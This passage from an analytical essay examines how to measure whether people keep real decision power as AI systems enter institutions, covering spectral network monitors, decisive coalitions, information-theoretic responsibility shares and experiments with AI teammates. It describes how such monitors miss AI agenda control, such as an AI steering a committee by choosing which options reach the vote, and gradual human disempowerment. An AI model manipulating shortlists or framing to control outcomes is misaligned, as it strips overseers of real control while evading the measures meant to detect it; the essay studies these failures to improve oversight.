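The paper describes these conditions as necessary but not sufficient for human agency. AI systems could meet all three and still determine which options people consider, or what they see before they decide. The paper also discusses measuring how much each participant's signals contribute to an outcome, but notes that a voter whose opinion comes entirely from AI-selected material would score high on such a measure. It adds that real influence usually has to be inferred from correlations, and that networks change in response to what happens on them. It describes its work on combinations of mechanisms, such as a company's use of internal prices, informal advice and formal votes, as barely started. The first monitor depends on this combination, because a bridge between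 two mechanisms exists only in a network that contains both.

### An eight-trader market

The post illustrates the Fiedler split with a market of four people and four AI traders. Traders watch others in their own group through edges of weight 1, and two weak links of weight 0.1 join the groups. The post gives λ2 as 0.19 and the next eigenvalue as 2.0. The Fiedler vector is positive for every person and negative for every AI trader. The post takes one divided by the eigenvalue as a typical time to converge, which implies that prices settle in about 0.5 units of time within a group and about 5 units across groups.

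With two such links, λ2 cannot be 0.19. If each person has the value 1 and each AI trader −1, only the two cross links contribute to the disagreement sum, which is 2 × 0.1 × 2² = 0.8. Dividing by the eight squared values gives 0.1, and since λ2 is the minimum of this ratio, it is at most 0.1. A value of 0.19 requires cross links with a total weight of at least 0.38, or about four links of 0.1. With only two, convergence across the groups takes at least 10 units, twice the stated time. The split between people and AI remains, and is sharper than the original figure implied.

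The eigenvalues of a slightly different market can be calculated exactly. The four people form a ring, in which each watches two others with weight 1, and the four AI traders form another. An edge of weight *w* joins each person to the AI trader in the matching position. The AI traders could be personal agents that deal with one another on their owners' behalf. A ring of four has the eigenvalues 0, 2, 2 and 4, and a matched pair has 0 and 2*w*. Fiedler showed that the eigenvalues of a network built this way are all the sums of one eigenvalue from each list. The eight eigenvalues are therefore 0, 2, 2, 4, 2*w*, 2 + 2*w*, 2 + 2*w* and 4 + 2*w*, and λ2 is the smaller of 2*w* and 2. At *w* = 0.1 it is 0.2, close to the post's figure.

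When *w* is below 1, the Fiedler vector puts the people on one side and the agents on the other. Above 1, it puts each person on the same side as their own agent and separates some pairs from others. In *Abrupt transition in the structural formation of interconnected networks*, Radicchi and Arenas (2013) proved that any two connected networks of equal size, joined in matched pairs, have such a threshold. The change is abrupt even in small systems. In their example of two random networks with 50 nodes each, the vector separates the networks at a coupling weight of 0.602 but not at 0.603. A rounding difference in the edge weights could therefore switch an institution close to its threshold from "divided" to "integrated".

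### When people lose touch with each other

Gradual disempowerment would presumably also weaken the edges between people. In the next table, the weight between each person and their agent stays at 0.3, the agents' ring stays at full strength, and the weights of the edges between people decrease.

| Weight of edges between people | λ2 of the whole network | Fiedler vector divides | λ2 inside AI group / λ2 inside human group |
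|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | people from agents | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | people from agents | 2 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | people from agents | 5 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | some pairs from other pairs | 10 |
| 0 | 0.26 | some pairs from other pairs | undefined |

λ2 of the whole network does not move while people lose four-fifths of their contact with each other. The division between people and agents then disappears when the human edges fall below about 0.18, so the third monitor would stop reporting a problem as the people's position became worse. The reason is general. Sahneh, Scoglio and Van Mieghem (2014), in *Exact Coupling Threshold for Structural Transition in Interconnected Networks*, derived the exact threshold and showed that it cannot exceed the λ2 of the less connected group. As the human group loosens, its own internal divisions become weaker points than the boundary with the agents. *Structural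 transition in interdependent networks with regular interconnections* (2018) adds the extreme case, in which one group is already in separate pieces and the threshold does not exist. Two departments that never speak to each other would therefore hide the boundary with the agents from the start, however weak it was.

The same formula makes the split hard to interpret when it does appear, because the split requires only weak edges between the groups. Weak edges are consistent with bypass, but also with a firm that keeps its AI agents in a sandbox, or one whose staff have tried the agents and gone back to doing the work themselves. The Fiedler vector is symmetric between its two sides (multiplying it by −1 changes nothing), so it doesn't show which side makes the decisions.

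The second monitor does better in the table because the ratio rises steadily while there is still time to react. However, a single assistant has no λ2 of its own, so the ratio is undefined in the office at every stage. The ratio also depends on group size. When a group grows from four members to eight, λ2 rises from 4 to 8 if everyone knows everyone else, but falls from 2 to 0.59 if the members form a ring. An organisation that doubled its number of AI agents could therefore raise or lower the ratio, depending on how it connected them.

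More seriously, a faster group does not necessarily gain influence. The proposal supposes that people end up adjusting to prices that the AI traders have already settled, but this does not happen in the process *dx*/*dt* = −*Lx* when edges run both ways. However fast the agents agree among themselves, the final price is the average of all eight starting values, and the people contribute half of it. The result changes if traders instead divide a fixed amount of attention, as in DeGroot's model. If the edges between agents have weight 10, those between people weight 1, and the cross links 0.1, the agents have 91% of the influence weight. They have it because they give people almost none of their attention, and the same figure can be calculated directly as their share of total degree. Speed could still matter if a trade or a decision closes before the slower group has responded, but this model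 has no deadlines and so cannot represent that.

Of the three monitors, only human betweenness, which is not an eigenvalue measure, reacts to an assistant that comes between people. The two eigenvalue monitors can detect separation, so they are candidates for detecting bypass, but they don't react to nominal presence.

### Markets, opinions and votes

The claim that the same mathematics applies to markets, opinion networks and voting has some support. *Eigenvalues in microeconomics* (2025) surveys economic models of opinion, negotiations over pollution and the regulation of large online marketplaces, and finds that the same kind of matrix recurs in them. Its entries describe the marginal effect of each participant on every other. The most prominent result in the survey is the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which concerns a matrix's leading eigenvector and underlies eigenvector centrality and influence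 weight. This shared mathematics does not give λ2 a common meaning across these fields, because the matrix and its purpose differ from model to model.

The case for these measures is strongest for opinion networks, because repeated averaging is a standard model of how opinions spread, and λ2 or the spectral gap sets its pace. Even there, the pace is a poor guide to what happens when AI is added. In Bos and Bosi's model, people average one another's views and take a share of their information from AI, which retrains on what people believe. Whether errors die out or grow depends on how strongly sharing amplifies them, how much people check, how much AI output a regulator filters, and how the AI retrains. The spectral gap affects only how long local errors persist. It is calculated from the attention people give one another, so it is the same whether AI supplies a tenth or nine-tenths of what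 they read.

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, likewise add to DeGroot's model an AI system that learns from everyone's beliefs and feeds a summary back. Under mild conditions, everyone still reaches a consensus, but the system changes whose information that consensus reflects, because it gives more weight to groups that are more heavily represented in its training data. Measuring only whether and how fast people come to agree would miss this shift.

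For markets, the proposal defines edges between traders who watch each other, and explicitly distinguishes these from transaction records. Nobody logs who watches whom, so an analyst would have to infer the edges, perhaps from prices that move together. Two traders who react to the same news would then appear linked even if neither knew the other existed, which would raise λ2. The averaging assumption is also less natural in markets, because a trader who believes the others have the price wrong can profit by betting against them instead of moving towards their view.

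Voting is the weakest of the three. The post argues that if one voter's preference shifts by a small amount *ε*, the outcome shifts in proportion to *ε*/λ2, so an electorate with a low λ2 is unstable. This does not follow from the averaging process, which preserves the average, so one voter's shift moves the average by *ε*/*n* in an electorate of *n*, however low λ2 is. The post also describes the matrix (*I* − *αL*)⁻¹ as nearly singular when λ2 is small, but this matrix multiplies the Fiedler pattern by 1/(1 − *αλ2*), which is then close to 1. A term like 1/λ2 does arise if a campaign keeps pushing one bloc up and the other down by the same total amount. The lasting difference between the blocs can then be as large as the push divided by λ2, but this describes polarisation rather than an unstable result. Close elections do depend on a few swing voters, but this is because majority rule has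 a threshold, which averaging lacks. The post describes voting as the least developed part of its analysis and accepts that a different voting rule may change what the eigenvalues mean.

They also propose to judge political health by the higher eigenvalues. An electorate in which λ2 is far below the next eigenvalue has one dominant division, while more even eigenvalues would indicate overlapping coalitions. By this standard, the office improves between stage 1, where λ2 is 0.354 and the next eigenvalue is 4, and stage 3, where seven of the eight non-zero eigenvalues are equal. Yet in stage 3 no two people can form a coalition without going through the assistant.

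All three applications assume that influence spreads by diffusion, with each participant moving some way towards their neighbours. Equilibria Network treats this as a first approximation and says it breaks down for the behaviour that matters most for AI safety, such as deliberately taking up a bridge position, anticipating what others will do, or forming alliances. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, separates the assumption into three parts: participants never move outside the range of views they have seen, the group's average stays the same, and the weight of a message depends only on who sends it. The second part fails when influence runs mostly one way, as it does with an assistant that never updates. An office with such an assistant can have the same record of who messaged whom as one whose assistant listens to everybody, and λ2 calculated from that record is 1.354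 in both. For networks of AI agents, *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (2026) treats connectivity as an opportunity to repair disagreement, with no guarantee that the agents average their views. Dhayalkar found that λ2 explained almost none of the variation in where simulated populations of language models ended up.

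## Formal measures of who decides

Suppose a loan reviewer at a bank receives an AI system's recommendation on each application and sends an approval or a refusal to the payments desk. In January the reviewer reads every file and overturns one recommendation in ten. By June the reviewer accepts every recommendation without reading the file. The reviewer's role has become nominal, but every measure calculated from the message log, including the three spectral monitors, is the same in both months. Being on the path between the AI system and the payments desk gives the reviewer only the opportunity to affect the outcome.

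Many institutions are about to rely on such reviewers. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) notes that US policymakers are quickly making human review their default safeguard for AI in government.

Two families of measures apply directly to decisions. Measures from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into a joint choice, describe who has the power to settle an outcome. Measures from information theory describe whose input the outcomes followed.

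### Decisive coalitions

Moon and Boudreaux build their model on decisive coalitions. A coalition (any group of participants) is decisive if its members get any option they agree on, whatever everyone else does. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose this power if any one member left. In a five-member committee that decides by simple majority, every group of three is a minimal decisive coalition.

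They propose three metrics: the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones, and their membership. They also name three pathways by which people lose their say. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power, which changes who belongs to the decisive coalitions. In AI agenda control, AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. Boudreaux, interviewed in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls agenda control the most subtle of the three, because people never learn of the options the AI left out.

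The five-seat committee shows how the metrics respond when AI systems take over seats one at a time.

| Seats held by AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal coalitions of people only | 10 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed minimal coalitions | 0 | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Minimal coalitions of AI systems only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Members in each minimal coalition | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Human share of the places in them | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% |

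The size of the coalitions never changes, because the voting rule alone fixes it. The human share of places in them falls at the same rate as the human share of seats, but the number of all-human coalitions falls much faster. With two AI members, three people who agree can still carry any vote, and the AI members need at least one person on their side. With three AI members, there are no all-human coalitions left, and the AI members can carry a vote without human support.

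Counting all-human minimal majorities exaggerates small changes in large bodies. In a chamber of 101 members, a single AI member removes just over half of these majorities, although it has only one vote. An alarm based on this count would go off at the first AI seat in any assembly, so the share of seats held by humans is a better guide until the AI members approach a majority.

Moon and Boudreaux also identify a formal end state, in which one minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. An institution where a single AI system decides everything fits this condition. The committee with three AI seats does not, even if its AI members always agree and therefore win every vote, because it still has ten minimal coalitions. As stated, the condition also fits a five-person committee that requires unanimity, because its only decisive coalition is all five members. The end state is therefore a warning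 about AI only when combined with the metric of who belongs to the coalition.

Besides the loss of skills, Boudreaux gives two reasons why people might be unable to leave such a state. The AI systems would have to agree to hand power back, and they might be too hard to remove from institutions that had come to rely on them. Only the first reason concerns coalitions, so Moon and Boudreaux recommend separately checking whether an organisation still has the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making.

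### When an AI system writes the shortlist

Now suppose that five people hold all five votes, and an AI system chooses which of twenty suppliers they vote on. An analyst who looks only at the vote will see no change. But if the analyst treats the shortlist as part of the decision, three people who agree on a supplier can secure it only if the AI system lists it, so every minimal coalition consists of three people and the AI system.

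| | Minimal coalitions | Members in each | Human share of places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Three people, after two lose their seats | 3 | 2 | 100% |
| Three people and two AI systems | 10 | 3 | 60% |
| Five people and an AI shortlist, counting only the vote | 10 | 3 | 100% |
| Five people and an AI shortlist, counting both steps | 10 | 4 | 75% |

Disenfranchisement changes the number and size of the coalitions, but all their members are still human, while enfranchisement changes only the membership. Agenda control changes none of the three metrics unless the analyst already knows that somebody or something filters the options and has included that step.

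Even the 75% in the last row can understate the AI system's power. Suppose five members are choosing between suppliers K, L and M. Two members rank them K, L, M, two rank them L, M, K, and one ranks them M, K, L. K beats L by three votes to two, L beats M four to one, and M beats K three to two. An AI system that decides which two suppliers go to the vote can therefore make any of the three win, each time with a majority of the members' votes.

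A shortlist can matter even if such cycles are uncommon. If the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking and the committee compares suppliers in pairs, an AI system that shortlists three of the twenty can still get any supplier chosen except the bottom two, by listing it with two that the majority ranks lower. The system has to know how members would vote, but it may well be able to learn that from the minutes of past meetings.

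The people on the committee might not feel that anything was wrong. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations, each with six possible actions. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the last situation every action led to a crash, and participants then rated their own moral responsibility. Those with one available action felt less responsible than everyone else, but the groups with two, four and six did not differ significantly. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

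This restriction was milder than a shortlist whose omissions nobody sees, because the greyed-out actions stayed on the screen and the simulated AI system was accurate. Feeling responsible is also different from having influence. Still, the result suggests that if an organisation asks its overseers whether they feel in charge, their answers may not reveal a problem until they have only one option left.

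### Whose input the outcomes followed

Decisive coalitions describe the power that the rules give people, so they don't capture the loan reviewer's case. If the bank's rules give the reviewer the final word, the only minimal decisive coalition is the reviewer alone, in both January and June. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as military applications, but a reviewer who signs everything would meet that minimum.

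Boudreaux suggests watching behaviour too: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI system's authority covers. Information theory offers a more general version of the override rate. It starts from entropy, written *H*(*Z*), which measures in bits how uncertain an outcome *Z* is. A yes-or-no outcome that is equally likely to go either way has an entropy of 1, and one that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty about *Z* that remains, on average, for someone who knows *Y*. The mutual information between a group's signals *X* and the outcome is the uncertainty that knowledge of the signals removes:

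*I*(*X*; *Z*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*X*)

This measure of a group's influence fails for the reviewer. A loan goes out exactly when the reviewer signs, so knowing whether the reviewer signed removes all uncertainty about the outcome. If the bank approves half of all applications, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum, in both months.

*Voting power* (Diskin and Koppel, 2010) distinguishes a voter's informativeness from their control. Informativeness is how much that voter's vote alone reduces uncertainty about the result, which is the mutual information between the vote and the result. Control is the uncertainty about the result that remains when everyone else has voted. If we treat the AI recommendation as the other vote, the reviewer's informativeness stays at 1 bit while their control falls from 0.47 bits in January to zero in June.

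*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) expresses the same idea as a share, *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*), where *Z* is the outcome and *Y* is everything the automation contributes. The share is 0 if the automation fully determines the outcome and 1 if the outcome is independent of it. The scale is unintuitive, since a reviewer who overturns 10% of recommendations has a share of 47%, and one who overturns 1% has a share of 8%. The formula also cannot separate judgement from noise, so a reviewer who overturned 10% of recommendations by clicking the wrong button would also have a share of 47%.

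Douer and Meyer apply the model to an operator who has the final word over a weapon system's classification of targets. The operator and the system receive different, imperfect evidence, and the operator weighs the two rationally. If the system is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, the human share drops below 20%, and if it is more than three times as good, the share is close to zero. An operator who is neither lazy nor overworked can therefore end up with only a nominal role by deferring to a system that is usually right. The share recovers when the operator's values differ from those built into the system. With a system three times as sensitive as the operator, it rises to between 40% and 50% if the operator's threshold for engaging a target is more than ten times higher or lower than the system's.

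People behave roughly as the model predicts. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) reports two laboratory experiments in which participants classified items with the help of systems of varying quality. The predicted shares correlated strongly with participants' measured contributions and with how much they thought they had contributed. The exception was people who classified poorly but had a far better system to help them. They relied on it too little, so their own share was larger than was good for the results. A rule that demands a high human share could reward people for underusing a better system.

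For the committee, the information measures add something that the coalition counts don't. The next table gives the shares for the people as a group, assuming each vote is equally likely to be yes or no and the people vote independently.

| Seats held by AI | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness, if AI members vote independently | 100% | 63% | 39% | 23% |
| Informativeness, if AI members always vote alike | 100% | 63% | 25% | 0% |
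| Control, if AI members vote independently | 100% | 90% | 77% | 61% |
| Control, if AI members always vote alike | 100% | 90% | 54% | 0% |

Coalition counts are the same whether three AI members are independent or copies of one model, but the people's control can differ. Independent AI members often split, which leaves the people a good deal of control. Copies may hardly ever split, and then the people's votes make no difference.

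### People who follow an AI system's framing

The main objection to information measures is that they can overlook where people's views come from. Suppose an AI system has no seat on a five-person committee but writes a briefing before each vote, and all five people always follow it. From the voting record alone, the people's informativeness is 100%. Their control is also 100%, because no one else votes. An analyst who knows about the briefings and can code each one as favouring yes or no can treat them as the *Y* in Douer and Meyer's formula, and the human share then drops to zero.

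Framing that never changes is even harder to detect, because entropy measures only variation. If the AI system shortlists K and L every time and members' preferences don't change, K wins every time. *H*(*Z*) is then zero, and the human share is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. An AI system that always leaves out small suppliers likewise leaves no variation to measure.

Bovens and Beisbart (2011), in *Measuring voting power for dependent voters through causal models*, measure voting power with counterfactuals instead. They ask, for example, how likely it is that the result would have been yes if a voter who voted no had voted yes. An opinion leader whose vote sways others can score well above an ordinary voter. When votes are independent and equally likely to go either way, the measure reduces to the Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power. This index gives each of the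 five committee members 37.5%, the chance that the other four split evenly.

One can similarly ask how often a committee would have decided otherwise if it had received a different briefing or shortlist. In principle, this works even if every actual briefing framed the issue the same way, because the comparison is with a hypothetical one. But the answer depends on causal knowledge that ordinary logs do not contain, so some researchers prefer to change the inputs experimentally.

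### Data and combinations

An analyst can calculate a graph metric from a message log, but to identify decisive coalitions they need to know the rules: voting thresholds, signing authority, software permissions, and who may put an item on the agenda. An auditor can identify these coalitions before anyone votes, so the approach is suitable for judging a planned use of AI. RAND is developing what Boudreaux calls agency audits, to assess how new models might affect human decision-making. The coalition approach is weakest in organisations where the real rules are informal.

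Information measures need the most data. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) points out that *H*(*Z*|*Y*), an average over many cases, cannot be calculated from a single past event. Small samples also show influence where there is none. If five people's yes-or-no opinions had no bearing on a fifty-fifty outcome, a record of 50 decisions would still show nearly half a bit of mutual information on average, and reducing this to 0.02 bits would take about a thousand decisions. A bank's loan desk makes that many in weeks, while a board may not in decades. The decisions also have to be of one kind and made under stable conditions. Douer and Meyer suggest repeating the calculation over time when people are still learning to use a system.

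An analyst can combine the three approaches when one log covers the same participants and decisions, and records the AI recommendation, the human decision and the outcome for each case. Logs of loan approvals, insurance claims and purchase requests come closest to meeting these conditions. In the decision network, the edge from the reviewer to the payments desk could have a weight of 0.47 in January and zero in June, and an edge from the AI system to the payments desk would carry the rest. Centrality measures calculated on that network would then reflect whether the reviewer is present in name only. Multiplying the shares for successive steps does not give the share for a whole chain of approvals, so the share for a longer chain must be calculated from end to end.

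A share of zero can still have an innocent explanation. A reviewer who reads every file carefully and corrects nothing because the recommendations are good produces the same log as one who has stopped reading.

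## Laboratory experiments on network position and influence

In a laboratory, the experimenter decides who can communicate with whom and so knows the network exactly, which means that missing records cannot explain a measure's failure. The experiments suggest that a central position brings influence when other people need something that can reach them only through that position. Centrality is a poor guide to influence when people bargain over deals that shut others out, or when everyone sees the same messages. In groups with AI members, changing what the AI is built to say can alter the outcome even when every position stays the same.

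### Notes passed through slots

*Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949) tested the ideas of Alex Bavelas of MIT, who had worked out a mathematical description of group structure. Leavitt seated 100 undergraduates in groups of five around a partitioned table, where they could communicate only by passing notes through slots. Each person held a card with five of six possible symbols, and the group had to find the one symbol that appeared on all five cards.

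Leavitt created four patterns by blocking some of the slots. In the wheel, four people could write only to the fifth. The chain was a line of five, and the circle was a closed ring. In the Y, one person had three contacts, one of whom was the only link to the fifth member. Five groups worked in each pattern for fifteen rounds, then everyone answered a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether the group had a leader. The first row of the table is calculated from the patterns, and the other rows are Leavitt's results.

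| | Wheel | Y | Chain | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most central position's share of all betweenness | 100% | 63% | 40% | 20% |
| People who named that position as leader, out of those who named any position | 23 of 23 | 17 of 20 | 12 of 18 | spread over all five |
| Messages in a group's most economical correct round (average) | 8.0 | 9.8 | 11.2 | 19.6 |
| How much members liked their job (0 to 100) | 47 | 58 | 62 | 66 |

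The more betweenness one position had, the more the members agreed that its occupant was the leader. In all five wheel groups, the outer members came to send their information to the person at the centre, who worked out the answer and sent it back. Any pattern needs at least eight messages, four to collect the information and four to distribute the answer. The people at the centre enjoyed their jobs most and those at the edge least. Leavitt thought this was because people at the edge depend on others for everything they do.

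Betweenness predicted who would be named leader less well for the second most central position in the Y. The person in that position had a betweenness of 3, compared with 5 for the centre, but only relayed notes between the centre and the fifth member. Just one participant named that position as leader, which makes it a human case of nominal presence.

A hub's mistakes also spread. In one wheel group, the person in the centre mistook the incoming notes for finished answers and passed them on, and the group struggled for several rounds. Circle groups made more errors than the others but corrected 61% of them, the highest rate of the four patterns.

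In the wheel, the other participants could communicate only through the person at the centre, because Leavitt had blocked the other slots. Offices rarely restrict communication this strictly. Leavitt distinguished the channels a group has from the ones it uses, and noted that even rigid organisations leave people considerable leeway. In some chain groups, a person next to the centre worked out the answer and passed it to the central person.

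### The same line of five, with bargaining

Karen Cook and colleagues (1983) changed how participants interacted along the network's edges by having connected pairs negotiate how to split 24 points. Each person could close only one deal per round, and a pair that failed to agree earned nothing. According to *Social Exchange Networks*, a review of such experiments by Neuhofer, Reindl and Kittel (2016), this became the standard design for many later studies.

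One of Cook's networks was a line of five people, F–E–D–E–F, like Leavitt's chain, except that the two people at the ends could also deal with each other, for only 8 points. D, in the middle, ranks first by the conventional centrality measures. The next table shows Leavitt's chain beside the profits from Cook's experiment, which *Power and Centrality* (Bonacich, 1987) reproduces.

| Position in the line | Betweenness | Named as leader in Leavitt's chain | Points earned from a 24-point deal in Cook's experiment |
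|---|---|---|---|
| Middle (D) | 4 | 12 | 10.0 |
| Next to the middle (each E) | 3 | 4 and 2 | 14.0 from D, 15.4 from F |
| End (each F) | 0 | 0 | 8.6 |

The person in the middle position (D) led when people pooled information but did worse when they bargained, because D could be left out of a deal. Every 24-point deal in this line is between an E and either D or an F. There are only two Es, so at least one of the other three people goes without one of these deals in each round. D has two possible partners, but each of them can turn instead to an F who has no other good offer. An E therefore loses little by not dealing with D, who gets nothing if both Es deal with their Fs.

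*Responses to Social Exchange and Social Exclusion in Networks*, a 1997 study, tested how people's demands change from round to round. Being left out lowered people's demands more than making a deal raised them. Those in weak positions therefore accept steadily smaller shares. In Cook's simulation of a thirteen-person network, the E positions received more than 19 of the 24 points.

Bonacich proposed a centrality measure that covers both experiments:

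*cᵢ* = Σⱼ *aᵢⱼ*(*α* + *βcⱼ*)

Here *α* only sets the scale. Well-connected contacts raise a participant's score if *β* is positive, which is right when information can be passed on, and lower it if *β* is negative, because a contact with many alternatives can deal with someone else. In the line of five, D scores about 12% more than E at *β* = 0.4. At *β* = −0.4, E scores twice as much as D and four times as much as F, which matches the order of the profits. Before choosing the sign, an analyst therefore has to know whether dealing with one participant rules out dealing with another, which a payment log does not record.

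An AI trader may not be limited to one deal per round. If each E could close two deals, everyone could get a deal and the two Es would compete for D, so the same network of possible deals would favour the middle position. Position also matters less when weaker participants can form a coalition. Neuhofer and colleagues describe a three-person experiment in which the two weaker participants could do this, and the resulting split was almost equal.

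Bonacich warned that the scores can mislead badly unless participants are alike in other respects, such as the quality of the information they provide. People and AI systems usually differ in these respects.

### Machines at the nodes

In an early experiment on the network position of machines, Shirado and Christakis (2017) placed simple bots at chosen positions in networks of people. Hemmatian and colleagues cite the experiment as a case in which embedded bots improved a group's coordination. But bots can improve coordination without having much influence over what the group decides.

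Dhayalkar studied groups made up only of language models, using eight small models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Dhayalkar first measured single exchanges, in which an agent stated its credence (its probability that a claim is true), read a peer's credence, and gave a revised figure. Under DeGroot averaging, the agent should move some way towards the peer. But when the two clearly disagreed, agents moved away in 5% to 24% of exchanges, depending on the model.

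Dhayalkar then ran 80 groups of twelve agents for each model, or 640 groups in all. The agents were connected in a complete network, a ring, a star or a small-world network (mostly local edges with a few long ones), and exchanged views on one of four claims for eight rounds. On false claims, changing the network moved a model's average final credence by at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while changing the model moved the average by up to 0.82. Groups of Llama-3.1-8B agents rejected the false claims, ending at 0.14, and groups of Gemma-3-4B agents ended at 0.79.

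The result for λ2 comes from simulations of 10,000 agents that followed rules fitted to the single exchanges. Across 27 networks, with λ2 between 0 and 5.49, λ2 and the average degree explained none of the variation in the final mean credence. Even under ordinary averaging, λ2 mainly affects how quickly agents agree rather than their final mean credence, so this result is weaker evidence against λ2 than it seems. Its use as a measure of speed is also in some doubt, because the gap between the most extreme views in the twelve-agent groups widened in 6% to 26% of rounds, which never happens under averaging.

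The simulations depart further from averaging when some agents are stubborn. Dhayalkar fixed up to a tenth of the agents at a credence of 0.95, which moved the final mean by at most 0.15. If the other agents had each moved halfway towards whichever neighbour they heard, fixing a tenth would have closed about four-fifths of the gap between their mean credence and 0.95 within the thirty simulated rounds. The main effect of the stubborn agents was to stop groups from agreeing. For one model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 91% to 17%. An assistant that never updates may thus have far less influence on other AI agents than DeGroot's model implies.

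These findings carry over only partly to mixed groups. Every agent in a group ran the same model, and if all the nodes drift in the same direction, it hardly matters which is central. In a mixed group it can matter a good deal. Suppose that people do average, and that an AI assistant does too but adds 0.05 to its own view in every round. The consensus then rises each round by 0.05 times the assistant's influence weight. In the invented office, that is about 0.01 per round in stage 2, where the assistant's weight is 19%, and 0.025 in stage 3, where it is 50%.

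The agents also exchanged little more than a number about a single claim, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones Dhayalkar tested. There is good evidence that network shape matters in human groups, but the best shape depends on the task. Hemmatian and colleagues report that densely connected groups do best on easy problems, because good solutions spread quickly, while sparser groups do better on hard ones because they keep considering more alternatives. The best shape also depends on how members copy one another.

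### AI-written messages and the choice of company

An AI system can change a human network without having a position in it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 people discuss divisive political topics online, in 80 sessions of 6 to 15 people. Participants started in groups of three or four and talked for four three-minute rounds. After each round, they could stay in their group, join another or start a new one.

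In 20 sessions, participants had no help. In another 20, GPT-4o suggested messages based only on the participant's own opinion, and it was instructed to reinforce that opinion even if it was divisive. In a third set of 20, the suggestions were also based on the other members' opinions and aimed at common ground. In the last 20, which the researchers ran later, participants got no suggestions, only a written reminder to consider the other members' opinions and look for common ground.

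The researchers drew an edge between any two people in the same group and measured stance assortativity, the correlation between the opinions of connected people. It runs from −1 to 1, and a high value means people are grouped with those who agree with them. Assortativity fell by 0.135 when the AI looked for common ground, a significant change compared with sessions without help. It did not change significantly when the AI reinforced each person's view, and the written reminder had no detectable effect on the network.

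The AI had the same position in both kinds of assisted session, so its position cannot explain the difference between them. Because the network contained only people, they accounted for 100% of every centrality measure throughout. Degree would even have been misleading, because participants whose AI reinforced their views gained conversation partners faster than those without help, while the groups' average opinions moved further apart.

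AI help had this effect by changing the tone of the conversations. Groups that exchanged many positive messages tended to become more mixed in the next round. People did not switch groups more often with AI help, and only 6% changed their opinion at any point, so the change in group makeup came from which groups people joined when they switched.

Of the AI suggestions that participants adopted, they sent 96% unchanged. Measured by edit distance, AI wrote 45% of messages in the sessions where it reinforced people's views and 37% where it looked for common ground. These messages went out under participants' names, although participants chose whether to send them. Those who relied most on AI also wrote to the group most often, so a log of who messaged whom would have shown them as the most active people in the discussion.

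### An AI member in a group chat

Nixon, Choi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, gave an AI system a seat of its own. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes their July 2026 study, *The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, in detail. Groups of undergraduates had about eighteen minutes in a shared chat to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. Seventeen groups had three students, and sixteen had two students and an AI teammate with the persona of a peer. (Full groups would make 83 students; the reported number is 80.)

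The AI was the most talkative member in all sixteen groups it joined, but its messages contained less new information than the students' did. The researchers used software that compares the content of messages to estimate how much each person took up what others had said. Students in groups with an AI scored 0.065 on this measure, compared with 0.098 for students in all-human groups. Other members also took up these students' contributions about a third less. Students in groups with an AI reported a weaker sense that everyone had an equal voice.

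Everyone in a shared chat can read everyone else's messages, so all members have the same degree and a betweenness of zero, with or without an AI. Message counts would distinguish the members but exaggerate the AI's influence, because it wrote the most in every group, yet the others did not take up its contributions significantly more than the students'. Weighting edges by uptake would come closer to measuring influence, and would show the link between the two students weakening.

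It is uncertain how much of that thinning the AI caused, because the groups with an AI also had one fewer student, which left each student with less human conversation to respond to. Pairs of students working without an AI would have helped separate the two explanations. Graffius (2026), in *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"*, adds that the AI was a lightweight model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with one fixed persona and replies capped at 50 tokens (a few dozen words). A quieter or more capable teammate might have had a different effect. Students felt less valued in groups where the AI talked more, but this is only a correlation because the researchers did not vary how much it talked.

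*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that members of all-human teams talked more often and for longer than members of teams with an AI pilot, and that the AI communicated more than its human teammates.

Nixon and colleagues saw no sign that the gap between the two kinds of group grew during the session, and concluded that the disadvantage was immediate. But one session cannot show whether it lasts. In *Out of sync* (2026), student teams worked with an AI teammate for five weeks. At first, teams whose agent was designed to be supportive rated their collaboration lower than teams whose agent focused on the thinking, but they later rated it higher, a reversal that a single session would have missed.

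## Lessons from interbank networks and financial contagion

Bank supervisors have worked on a similar problem since the 2008 financial crisis. They try to use records of who deals with whom to tell whether trouble is building up, but unlike experimenters, they cannot choose the network or see all of it. Researchers have tested some of the resulting measures against real crises, which gives a rough idea of how much warning such measures can provide.

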